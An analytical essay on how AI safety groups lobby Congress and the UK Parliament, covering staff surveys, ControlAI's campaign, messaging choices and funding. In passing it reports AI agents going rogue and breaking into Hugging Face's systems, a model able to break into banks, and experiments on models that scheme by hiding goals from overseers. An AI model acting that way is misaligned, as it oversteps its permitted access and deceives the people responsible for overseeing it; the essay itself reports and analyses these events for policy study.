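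The organiser was explaining why PauseAI US's lobbying mattered, so had a reason to present the meetings favourably, and didn't say how many of the 16 offices were receptive. The Center for AI Policy has described getting "blank stares". But the organiser's first observation is believable and rather discouraging. Experts had been visiting Congress for well over a year by then, yet offices on the relevant committees still hadn't taken in the danger that worried the safety groups most. Perhaps earlier visitors had played it down, as Orpheus did, or the aides they briefed had changed jobs.

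Members' comments to the press that year were cooler. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier AI. In 2024, as co-chair of a House task force on AI, he told Politico that perhaps people should be scared, but that a law needed more than that. He wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". He said colleagues had become more realistic, and that the dangers did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

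Obernolte was dismissing a caricature, but Lieu's complaint was fair. A legislator has to specify what a company must do and what happens if it doesn't, and "advanced AI might kill everyone" is not enough to determine either. An advocate could have answered with a specific scenario, though in 2024 nearly all such scenarios were hypothetical.

By December the urgency had gone. Schumer said that he and Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation before the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans backed out after the November election. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) describes the prevailing mood as hands-off.

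### What the surveys of staff measured

All of this evidence comes from advocates or from members speaking in public. Anonymous surveys of staff avoid both problems. Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, runs one called the Canvass with LSG, a public affairs firm. According to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025), LSG surveys chiefs of staff, legislative directors, communications directors, press secretaries and staff directors online.

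In a 2023 survey of congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 63 percent said their member thought it important for the sitting Congress to prioritise legislation on the potential risks of AI, and 14 percent said their member thought it unimportant. The share answering "important" was 71 percent among Democrats and 55 percent among Republicans. But only 13 percent thought AI regulation was likely to pass that year, compared with 20 percent for rail safety legislation and 82 percent for renewing the law that funds the aviation regulator.

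Staff were no more hopeful three years later:

| Survey | What staff thought likely to pass | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI regulation, that year | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| 2025 | A law overriding state AI rules, in 2026 | 25% | 11% | 38% |
| April 2026 | A federal AI framework, in the Congress ending in January 2027 | 11% | 5% | 18% |

The fall from 13 to 11 percent is too small to show a real change. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) had 85 respondents, 41 Democrats and 44 Republicans. Punchbowl's slides for 2023 and April 2026 don't give sample sizes, but if the samples were similar, the fall was from 11 people to nine, and each figure would have a margin of error of about seven points.

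The wording also changed, and by 2026 a "federal AI framework" could mean a law whose main purpose was to stop states from regulating, which many safety advocates opposed. In April 2026, Republican staff were more hopeful than Democratic staff about all five bills on Punchbowl News's list, including the Farm Bill, probably because their party controlled Congress. The gap therefore does not show that Republicans had become more concerned about AI safety than Democrats.

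The Canvass also leaves out most of the people advocates meet. It covers senior staff, who sign up to take part, whereas Orpheus mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents. The Canvass is better evidence about the senior staff those aides report to, who decide whether a request reaches the member.

Another survey, CNCT's Capitol Pulse, asked aides how AI regulation should be divided. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57 percent favoured a combination of federal and state rules, while 37 percent wanted federal rules only. State rules only and presidential orders got 3 percent each. The survey dates from early 2026, when President Trump was pushing to keep states from regulating AI. Support for a mix was almost the same among Republican aides (57.5 percent) and Democratic aides (57 percent). HillFaith doesn't give the number of respondents,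 so the party figures may be less precise than they appear.

None of these surveys measured whether staff believe AI could cause a catastrophe. "Potential risks" in the 2023 question could mean job losses, deepfakes or biased hiring software, and an aide can want state AI laws for any of those reasons. The forecasts are about what Congress will do, and Congress passes few bills on any subject. The forecasts do fit what Orpheus heard, since most senior staff said their bosses cared about AI risks but hardly any expected a law.

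### Who has spoken about it in public

One independent analyst spent about $300 using two AI models to assess what every member of Congress had said publicly about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements. GPT-4o then scored them on how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can), how worried the member was about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how much competition with China drove the member's views.

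Claude found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The analyst listed 21 members who took AGI seriously, but taking it seriously did not reliably mean worrying about catastrophe. Seven of the 21 were listed mainly because they wanted to beat China to AGI or win the race. The other 14 had at least some concern about safety, in several cases heavily qualified. They included four Republicans: Josh Hawley, Mike Rounds, Dan Crenshaw and Nathaniel Moran. Taking AGI seriously didn't follow party lines, but the members most worried about humanity's survival were mostly Democrats.

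The analyst checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but the scores are less reliable. Hawley is quoted as saying that Americanism and "the transhumanist revolution" cannot coexist, which could be an objection to merging people with machines rather than a warning about extinction. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list because he said AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, but many people believe that without expecting AGI. Silence is just as ambiguous, because a member may be worried but think that saying so would win no votes. Fourteen is a rough count of members who had spoken publicly, and it predates the events of summer 2026.

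### Alarm returns

At a June 2025 hearing on AI, members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party spoke much more directly about loss of control. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised the possibility that any country, "including our own", might lose control of an AI system. Seth Moulton, another Democrat, suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

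Tokuda and Johnson were responding to testimony from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who by 2026 ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Their responses are among the clearest recorded examples of members reacting on the spot to a warning like the safety groups' own. Transformer's writer still wondered whether the optimism was wishful thinking, since Congress seemed ready at the time to block state AI regulation for ten years.

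Members' reactions were just as mixed at a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics on April 16, 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces a news account of the meeting. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits, and imagined finding in ten years that "the house is on fire". Many members worried about the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into banks and government agencies.

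Other members raised different subjects. One worried about federal employees pasting sensitive data into chatbots, another about sexual deepfakes, and a third about military AI refusing to let American forces kill. Burlison compared a factory's automation to *Star Trek* and asked how a district could attract AI firms. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, responded to Crane's fear by saying "I don't think it's going to kill us", but recommended that the government spend heavily on safety research.

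Six days later, four Republican senators discussed AI at a Capitol Hill bar. The Washington Times (2026) reports an emerging consensus there that the federal government should head off the states and encourage development. Punchbowl News' *Democratic Hill aides* dates LSG's survey to 6–24 April, so the 11 percent who expected a federal framework answered in the same month that some members were openly frightened.

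### Ten days in September

On 10 August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Sanders (2026) wrote to three company heads that new stories were appearing almost every day about companies losing control of their technology. On 3 September he became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

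Most of Congress was preoccupied with a budget bill, a war with Iran and re-election when Irwin, a reporter, asked people on Capitol Hill whether it might act on the recent incidents. The usual reply was "I'll tell you if I have something," which Irwin (2026) calls "polite dismissal" in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, published on 4 September. Twenty representatives had signed a letter to the Speaker asking for open hearings, but one staffer said the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". Irwin's description of staff is close to what Orpheus found three years earlier, except that the aides Orpheus described were more curious.

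Four days later, Coxon published a resignation post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". It had more than 110 million views within days. The post spread faster after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed it and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours.

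Members now reacted quickly. On 14 September Schumer demanded a classified briefing for every senator and said, "If Trump does not act, Congress must." Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said lawmakers had to "act urgently". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Lieu, who in 2024 had wanted to know what the harm was, was promoting a bill with Moran to make companies include a way to shut their systems down. Lieu told CNN that if that proved impossible, people might as well go to a South Pacific island "and wait for the apocalypse". *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP news agency report carried by eNCA, describes these reactions.

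The warnings did not move the people with the most power to schedule or sign a law. Speaker Johnson warned that holding an emergency session would mean losing the race to China, and preferred a meeting with AI executives. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no agreement among lawmakers to match the sudden agreement among company leaders. Cruz, "frustrated" by the stalled talks with Klobuchar, told Everett and Gold that the Commerce Committee could consider a bill only after the election.

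Several alarmed members recast the warning in more familiar terms. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about human extinction, but Schumer wanted the briefing to cover testing of frontier models, China's access to chips, and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Cruz wrote of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressing for a vote on their evaluation bill, wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc AI could cause in computer networks. Lieu and Sanders, who had both been worried for years, went further.

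### How much of the change could visits explain?

The visits were probably not the main cause of the alarm in Congress, given the timing. Safety groups had been visiting congressional offices since 2023. During that time the mood in Congress went from curiosity to indifference, recovered somewhat in 2025, and turned to alarm in about ten days in September 2026. ControlAI was briefing perhaps eight new offices a month, which is too slow to produce such a sudden change.

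Those who described the change at the time gave other reasons. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the rogue agents in a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Gold (2026) writes in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Coxon's warning "jolted awake" some lawmakers. The replies Irwin got in early September suggest that the break-in alone hadn't been enough, so the resignation and the company leaders' support for slowing down probably mattered more. Some of the jump may also be only apparent, because the Senate returned from recess on 14 September and senators who had been at home for weeks suddenly faced many reporters asking about AI.

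Members' explanations aren't perfect evidence either. A senator would much rather cite a national incident than a half-hour with a lobbyist, and may not know what an aide learned from such a meeting. But dates alone can make visits seem more influential than they were. PauseCon's volunteers, for example, finished their office visits on 14 April, two days before Crane asked about destruction. Nothing published connects them to Crane, and the members at the roundtable were talking about Mythos.

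Claims about the industry's influence need the same caution. Politico reported in 2024 that lobbying led by IBM and Meta had caused key lawmakers to soften their language, and noted that Obernolte's scepticism followed months of conversations with IBM and its allies. This also infers influence from the order of events, though the inference is stronger because the conversations were with Obernolte himself. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes Altman touring Capitol Hill in June 2026 to promote OpenAI's plan for federal oversight, months before he backed a slowdown. If meetings change minds, Altman's are at least as likely to have done so as a volunteer's.

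The visits may at least have prepared some offices to respond. Solender reports that the warnings "breathed new life" into existing bills, including Lieu's. By 10 September, before the Klobuchar–Cruz bill was public, advocacy groups and AI companies were giving staff comments on the draft. That suggests staff already knew which groups to ask. Orpheus had thought in 2023 that the trip was valuable mostly for finding out which aides to call when a bill came along. The comments evidently didn't settle the matter, since AI safety groups were among those who complained that the talks risked letting the industry police itself.

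Advocates may also have influenced Congress without visiting congressional offices. Before leaving for Washington, Orpheus helped draft the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. Orpheus expected little from it, but later judged that this work had been more than 100 times as impactful as many other projects.

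## Should a group speak of extinction or ask for something narrower?

The extinction statement that Orpheus helped to draft described the danger bluntly but asked only that the world treat it as a priority. A group that visits Congress also has to decide how frankly to describe the risk and, separately, how much to ask for. People often treat these as one decision and cite an aide's dislike of a ban as proof that advocates shouldn't mention extinction.

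| Group | How it describes the danger | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Bluntly, including AI that escapes human control | Compulsory audits |
| ControlAI in Britain, to mid-2026 | Bluntly, as a risk of extinction | Binding regulation |
| ControlAI in Congress | Bluntly, as a risk of extinction | A global ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI US | Bluntly, as a risk of extinction | A treaty first, with the AI Risk Evaluation Act as a fallback |
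| Encode | Mostly through harms that people already feel | Safety laws in one state after another, and no federal override of them |
| CAIS Action Fund | As a threat to national security | Security measures and more American chip factories |

The Center made almost the same two choices as ControlAI's British campaign, even though it declined to push for the ban that ControlAI wants.

### What each approach assumes

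Green-Lowe concedes that a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits, if governments could enact and enforce one, but he saw no way for the Center to bring that about. When its staff talked to aides about a ban or a pause, the usual result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Aides who heard about mandatory audits instead invited the staff back, introduced them to more senior colleagues and asked them to comment on their offices' own bills.

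Green-Lowe also thinks audits would make a later pause possible. In 2025 the government had no list of the country's data centres and too few experts to decide which models counted as advanced. He estimated that the government would need at least several months to prepare before it could order a company to stop. The Center's bill would have required reports on large purchases of AI chips and made it easier to hire specialists, so that a future government could act sooner. This argument also depends on Congress not considering the subject closed once it has passed an audit law.

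ControlAI assumes that most lawmakers have never heard the warning about extinction, so the main job is to deliver it. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) describes telling lawmakers what is at stake "without mincing words". ControlAI's second premise is that the only way to avert extinction is to make sure nobody builds superintelligence. If that is right, an office that backs audits has put its effort into something that won't work. But the premise is very strong. Someone who thinks audits would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth has a good reason to want them, even if a ban would cut it by more.

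PauseAI US wants to keep raising the treaty until politicians see supporting it as normal. Asking for the treaty first may also make the Evaluation Act look mild. But the Act could look more extreme to an aide who dislikes the treaty and sees the Act as the first step towards it.

Encode's Sneha Revanur told Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview that the aim is to build political power as well as pass bills. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious AI safety bill that Encode had cosponsored. The state later passed a more modest one, SB 53, which requires AI companies to submit safety plans. Revanur admits that many companies were already writing such plans voluntarily. She values the law because it gives a large state practice at regulating AI, and because each law makes the next one easier to pass. Illinois, for example, has since passed a requirement for outside audits, which California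 had left out.

Revanur believes SB 1047 had to fail for SB 53 to succeed. PauseAI could cite this as a case where a large request helped a later, smaller one pass. The Center could reply that only the smaller one became law. One pair of bills can't settle which group is right, and state legislatures pass laws far more readily than Congress does.

Encode's approach also depends on people who join over one issue continuing to lobby on others. A singer who wants protection from voice cloning has no particular reason to care about loss of control of AI, and may stop lobbying once Congress has dealt with cloning.

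### ControlAI's British campaign

The best evidence that politicians will respond to blunt warnings comes from Britain, where ControlAI began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024 with no connections. By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza, 125 had signed its statement. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work, holding more than 160 meetings.

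About one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers signed the statement, though García Martínez, who gave many of those briefings, had heard at the outset that such strong wording would never win their support. By May 2026, ControlAI was reporting that about 48.5 percent of politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

The rise from a third to nearly a half may mean that the briefings got better or that each new signature reassured the next politician. Some of the rise could also come from how ControlAI counted, since the later figure leaves out politicians who already supported the campaign before the meeting and those who signed by email or just before the meeting began. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different uncommitted politicians, 48.5 percent would be only 78 people, so roughly 45 of the 125 signatories, or more than a third, must have signed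 in some other way. ControlAI attributes five to ten of the signatures to emails from constituents.

The politicians who took meetings were also self-selected. One who thinks that talk of extinction is absurd can ignore the email and never be counted as a refusal. García Martínez began with parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI, then found that writing to strangers worked better than expected. The 48.5 percent is useful, but it is the share of politicians who signed among those who agreed to meet, and the share among all parliamentarians would be lower.

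Politicians who sign the statement ask for much less than ControlAI's reputation might suggest. The first sentence cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs who have called extinction a risk worth prioritising, and a politician can sign that without claiming to know whether they are right. In the second part, signatories themselves say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They end by asking Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

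Many politicians supported ControlAI's moderate request even though the group spoke frankly about extinction. ControlAI didn't try a softer message on anyone, so its campaign can't show whether frankness worked better.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was at or near the top for speed. Besides their ties to ControlAI, which they disclose, they let it comment on a draft.

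Several of the eight are poor comparisons. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and a Palestinian solidarity campaign signed up local councillors. Results UK built up its total over 40 years by counting members of informal parliamentary groups. The Conservative Environment Network asked MPs only to accept some broad principles, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group was made up of sitting MPs who wrote letters together.

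The closest matches are Zero Hour, which sought support for a climate and nature bill; the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union; and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which wanted a binding climate law. Dividing the evaluation's totals by months and by staff gives these rates:

| Campaign | Lawmakers signed | Months | Lawmakers per month | MPs per month | Lawmakers per month for each parliamentary worker |
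|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | about 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.9–3.7 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |

ControlAI did well on total signatures and on signatures per worker, but it gathered MPs' signatures no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. This matters for anyone hoping to repeat the campaign in Congress, where every member has to win elections. Members of the House of Lords don't face elections, so they risk less by signing something that sounds alarming.

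The evaluation gives less weight to the Big Ask because its supporters in Parliament only had to sign a motion. That is fair, but ControlAI's supporters also only had to sign a statement, and the evaluation rates that as a "high" request. The Big Ask also led to a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008.

ControlAI did have one disadvantage. The other campaigns took up subjects that politicians had known about for years, whereas only one sitting legislator in the world, Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI started. Collecting 125 signatures from there is impressive. But comparing recruiting speeds across different subjects can't show whether bluntness helped. Testing that would require another AI campaign that approached similar politicians with a gentler message.

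### Lessons from the first 70 briefings

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from asking chatbots to do simple tasks. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Someone with that experience will find extinction hard to take seriously, no matter who has warned of it. García Martínez recommends giving real examples of worrying behaviour, such as Apollo Research's experiments on AI models that scheme, meaning that they pursue a goal while hiding it from the people in charge.

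Some listeners had an unspoken reason for feeling safe. One parliamentarian was sure a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, because "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests replying with a question, such as whether boards always work perfectly. Other listeners were fatalistic, and asked how anyone could manage AI when governments hadn't even removed videos of suicides from the internet. More frightening facts would probably have made them feel worse, and they needed to hear about something that could still be done.

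A politician must also be able to repeat the argument to constituents and colleagues, so García Martínez avoids jargon and dense detail. On this account, being blunt takes a lot of preparation. The briefings lasted about 45 minutes, 50% longer than the usual meeting in Washington, and were normally with the person who could sign.

Groups that lobby Congress usually meet with an aide, who then has to retell the argument to the member. A claim that needs 45 minutes of background could easily reach the member as "some people came in and said AI will kill us all".

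### When ControlAI asked for more

In September 2026 ControlAI's British supporters faced a much larger request. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

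If all 70 had also signed the earlier statement, about three-quarters of its Westminster signatories would have gone on to support a ban. The real share is probably lower, because the letter may have attracted new people. Some people certainly signed both the letter and ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, including Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to start with a modest request and build up, but politicians may have had reasons to sign in September that they didn't have in May. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers that summer, and Coxon's resignation post appeared on the same day as the bill. Supporting the bill was also fairly safe, since the government opposed it and, as Out-Law notes, bills of this kind very rarely become law.

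ControlAI had meanwhile worked with Sobel on something narrower. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal, supported by more than ten MPs from several parties, to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. This power wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, so even ControlAI has found partial measures worth asking for, at least in Britain.

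### Do blank stares still meet a ban?

Green-Lowe's report of blank stares is one advocate's summary, and he didn't say in how many meetings anyone raised a ban. He gave it in a fundraising post, while explaining why the Center had chosen audits. The Center wasn't campaigning for a ban, so its staff had little reason to practise arguing for one. PauseAI US's organiser, who was campaigning for one, described a few offices in late 2024 as receptive even to a pause.

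The stares were a reaction to the request, though, not to the danger. Green-Lowe was startled by how many aides had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe, or had never heard the argument put "calmly and simply enough" for them to consider it. Aides kept inviting the Center back as it continued to tell them about the risk. Its experience supports asking for audits, but it doesn't support hiding the reason for them.

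Orpheus regrets having played down loss of control in 2023. That regret is useful evidence because Orpheus tried the softer approach in dozens of meetings, but it doesn't prove that a franker one would have gone better.

Timing matters more for the request. In 2025, Green-Lowe thought that any binding rule for American AI developers was at the edge of what Congress would discuss. Congress had recently produced two long reports on AI, and he says the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes dismissing the risk. An aide who heard about a ban at that time had no bill to look up and no colleague to consult.

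By late September 2026, Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a regulator has written safety rules, and commit the US to seeking agreements with other countries, according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. If a visitor mentions a ban today, a congressional aide will probably already have an opinion, which may depend on the member's party.

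Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill's backers as leading progressives, and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) adds that they want Democratic presidential candidates to take it up. Many Republican offices will be wary of anything associated with Sanders, even if the member is very worried about AI. Smaller proposals have won support from both parties more easily. On the day Sanders announced the ban, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill's federal guidelines for using AI agents would be voluntary.

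A group that wants a ban could describe it to Republicans as an agreement with China that protects American security. Connor Leahy, now ControlAI's US director, used this argument with the hostile aide who suspected his visitors of wanting China to win. More generally, Leahy advised treating the proposal as common sense, arguing that nobody should want to build something smarter than themselves that they can't control.

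This is Leahy's own account, and giving an aide pause is much less than winning a cosponsor. It is still useful because the aide had misunderstood the request. Leahy explained that America wouldn't be stopping alone, without playing down the danger or asking for less. If a group had responded to the same insult by asking for audits instead, it would not have learned whether the aide objected to a ban or only to losing a race.

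### Does frankness cost credibility?

The clearest recent evidence that a lawmaker can reject a doomsday warning and still back a moderate measure comes from Solender (2026), *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that bringing "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility", which is what cautious advocates fear. But the same lawmaker thought Congress needed a better grasp of AI and supported a select committee on it, partly so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to learn the subject.

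Other members took the warning more seriously but disagreed about what to do, so even a blunt warning evidently didn't commit anyone to a large request. Dozens called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Sanders wanted a ban, while Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican partner on the shutdown bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence.

Coxon had an insider's credentials, which most visitors lack, and had given up equity to speak. A volunteer who says the same thing to an aide is more likely to sound extreme. García Martínez's habit of showing the list of eminent signatories first is a sensible way to compensate.

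Honesty is also a reason to speak of extinction, whether or not doing so gets results. García Martínez argues that advocates who believe humanity could die out help nobody by concealing it. Revanur warns that a skilled persuader can master a message without ever asking whether it is true. An advocate can honestly ask for less than they want, as Green-Lowe did by saying openly that a moratorium would be better, but it is much harder to be honest while hiding the main reason for the visit.

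On the present evidence, a group that believes AI could cause human extinction should say so in every office, attribute the claim to people the aide will respect, and ask each office for something it might do. The case for opening with a request for a ban is weaker. It has improved a lot since 2025, but mostly among progressive Democrats.

### What a fair trial would look like

Advocates could test the two choices together. They would email offices the same short request to discuss AI safety, so that differences between the pitches couldn't affect which offices agreed to meet. They would then randomly assign each willing office to one of four versions of the meeting. Half the offices would hear that leading scientists think AI could kill everyone, and half would hear about hackers and biological weapons. Within each half, some visitors would ask for compulsory audits and the others for a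 treaty banning superintelligence. Visitors giving the narrower warning would still answer truthfully if an aide asked about extinction.

The random assignment should balance parties and committees. All the meetings should take place within a few weeks, because an event like Coxon's resignation could otherwise affect the results more than the choice of version does. People who didn't know which version an office had heard would then record whether it offered a second meeting, whether someone more senior came, and what the member said about AI over the next six months.

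The main difficulty is that Congress has too few offices for the trial to detect a small effect. If 30 percent of offices normally offer a second meeting, the trial would need about 93 offices for each message, or 186 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 50 percent. The same 186 could also test the two requests, since each office would hear one message and one request. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, a little over half the offices agreed to meet ordinary constituents, so the organisers might have to write to about 340 offices to get 186 meetings. If the better message raised the rate of second meetings only to 40 percent, the trial would need more than 700 offices, which is more than there are members of Congress.

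Aides in different offices also talk to one another, and might notice that the same group had given them different reasons for its visit. A trial could show which request gets more support, but not which would do more good. If 20 offices agreed to back audits and five agreed to back a treaty, the better choice would still depend on how much safer each policy would make people.

PauseAI US could run a smaller version at its next fly-in. Its volunteers already make both requests, so half could begin with the treaty and half with the bill.

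## Does it matter that the groups are small, new and funded by few donors?

An organisation running a trial that follows hundreds of offices for six months must still be able to pay its staff at the end. The Center for AI Policy, which has reported more congressional meetings than any other AI safety group, shut down most of its work two years after it started.

### The Center for AI Policy's two years

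The four volunteers who launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023 had no political experience. The group named Thomas Larsen chief executive and Green-Lowe legislative director in its launch announcement, where it also said it was short of funds. Its first money came from private donors and a fund called Lightspeed Grants.

The Center made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the founding team left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe, whose job had been to write and review legislation, now had to manage the staff and recruit more. He also wrote all the funding applications until October 2024.

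Recruiting was slow because most people with a record of caring about AI safety were philosophers or computer scientists who didn't know how Congress worked, while people who knew Congress had rarely thought about the risk. Green-Lowe hired some of each and had them teach one another. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to John Mica, a Florida Republican, and Kate Forscey had advised Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, on technology. By January 2025 the Center had ten staff. It had two lobbyists to cover all 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

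In 2024 raising money was easier than hiring. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took about 80 hours to find a new employee and one hour to raise that person's salary for a year.

In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. It had unsuccessfully asked eight funders for money, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely finance. The Center needed at least $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. By May it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly five weeks.

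It isn't clear why the donors lost interest. Green-Lowe writes that none of them gave him a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was a good way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the Center wasn't worth funding. People familiar with the funders blame the Center more, mainly for hiring too quickly and putting people in jobs that didn't suit them.

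Two readers of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested two other explanations. One was that hostile press coverage had made prominent donors nervous. The other was that funders with investments in AI companies, or close ties to investors, avoid groups that might slow those companies down. Both readers admitted they had no evidence that this had happened to the Center. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says the field needs more donors, partly to support organisations that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation "is not well-positioned to support". Counting the Center among them would be a guess.

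The appeal failed. According to a notice on its donations page, the Center for AI Policy stopped most of its active work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve to review important federal bills in confidence and support a network of volunteers. Restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

The Center may therefore keep some of its contacts in Congress through the bill reviews, but the notice doesn't give the number of offices that use the reviews. The regular meetings its two lobbyists held can't have continued without them. The Center also had fifteen proposals with offices working on the defence and spending bills, and had planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn.

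Green-Lowe had warned that closing the Center would make it harder for later advocates to succeed. The closure doesn't seem to have made meetings harder to get, since ControlAI began briefing congressional offices at about the same time and had reached more than 90 of them by the following spring. But a new group still has to introduce itself to aides, who have no particular reason to expect this one to last.

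### Lobbying money

The Center and CAIS both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, according to Bordelon's Politico article *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024). Other figures for the safety groups come from official filings, including those of Encode AI (2025) and Allegiance Strategies (2026), a firm that lobbies for the nonprofit American Security Fund. Congress.wiki adds up the AI Policy Network's filings. For comparison, the table includes one company's spending, from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and a total for all AI lobbying, from Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026).

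| Who lobbied | Period | Disclosed spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS and the Center for AI Policy | October–December 2023 | Close to $100,000 each | Bordelon |
| Center for AI Policy | January–March 2025 | $77,591 | Legis1 |
| Encode, with its own staff | April–June 2025 | $50,000 | Encode AI |
| AI Policy Network, through an outside firm | Four filings | $130,000 in all | Congress.wiki |
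| American Security Fund, through an outside firm | April–June 2026 | $30,000 | Allegiance Strategies |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | Nearly $2 million | Axios |
| Everyone lobbying on AI | 2025 | $130 million | Bloomberg Government |

The $130 million averages $32.5 million a quarter, about 420 times what the Center spent in early 2025. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in three months than the Center needed for a year of salaries, rent and events. Legis1 puts the Center's lobbying spending from late 2023 to March 2025 at $483,720, about a quarter of what Anthropic spent in those three months.

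These comparisons are rough. A lobbying report gives a single total covering all subjects, so anyone estimating what a large company spends on AI lobbying has to decide how much of the total to count. The bills listed in a filing can also be misleading. The American Security Fund's mid-2026 report includes the Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023, which expired with an earlier Congress.

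Lobbyist counts show a similar pattern. *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in 2025. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Many worked for several clients, and the client was a company or trade group in 82 percent of lobbyist-client pairings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce alone used 91 lobbyists.

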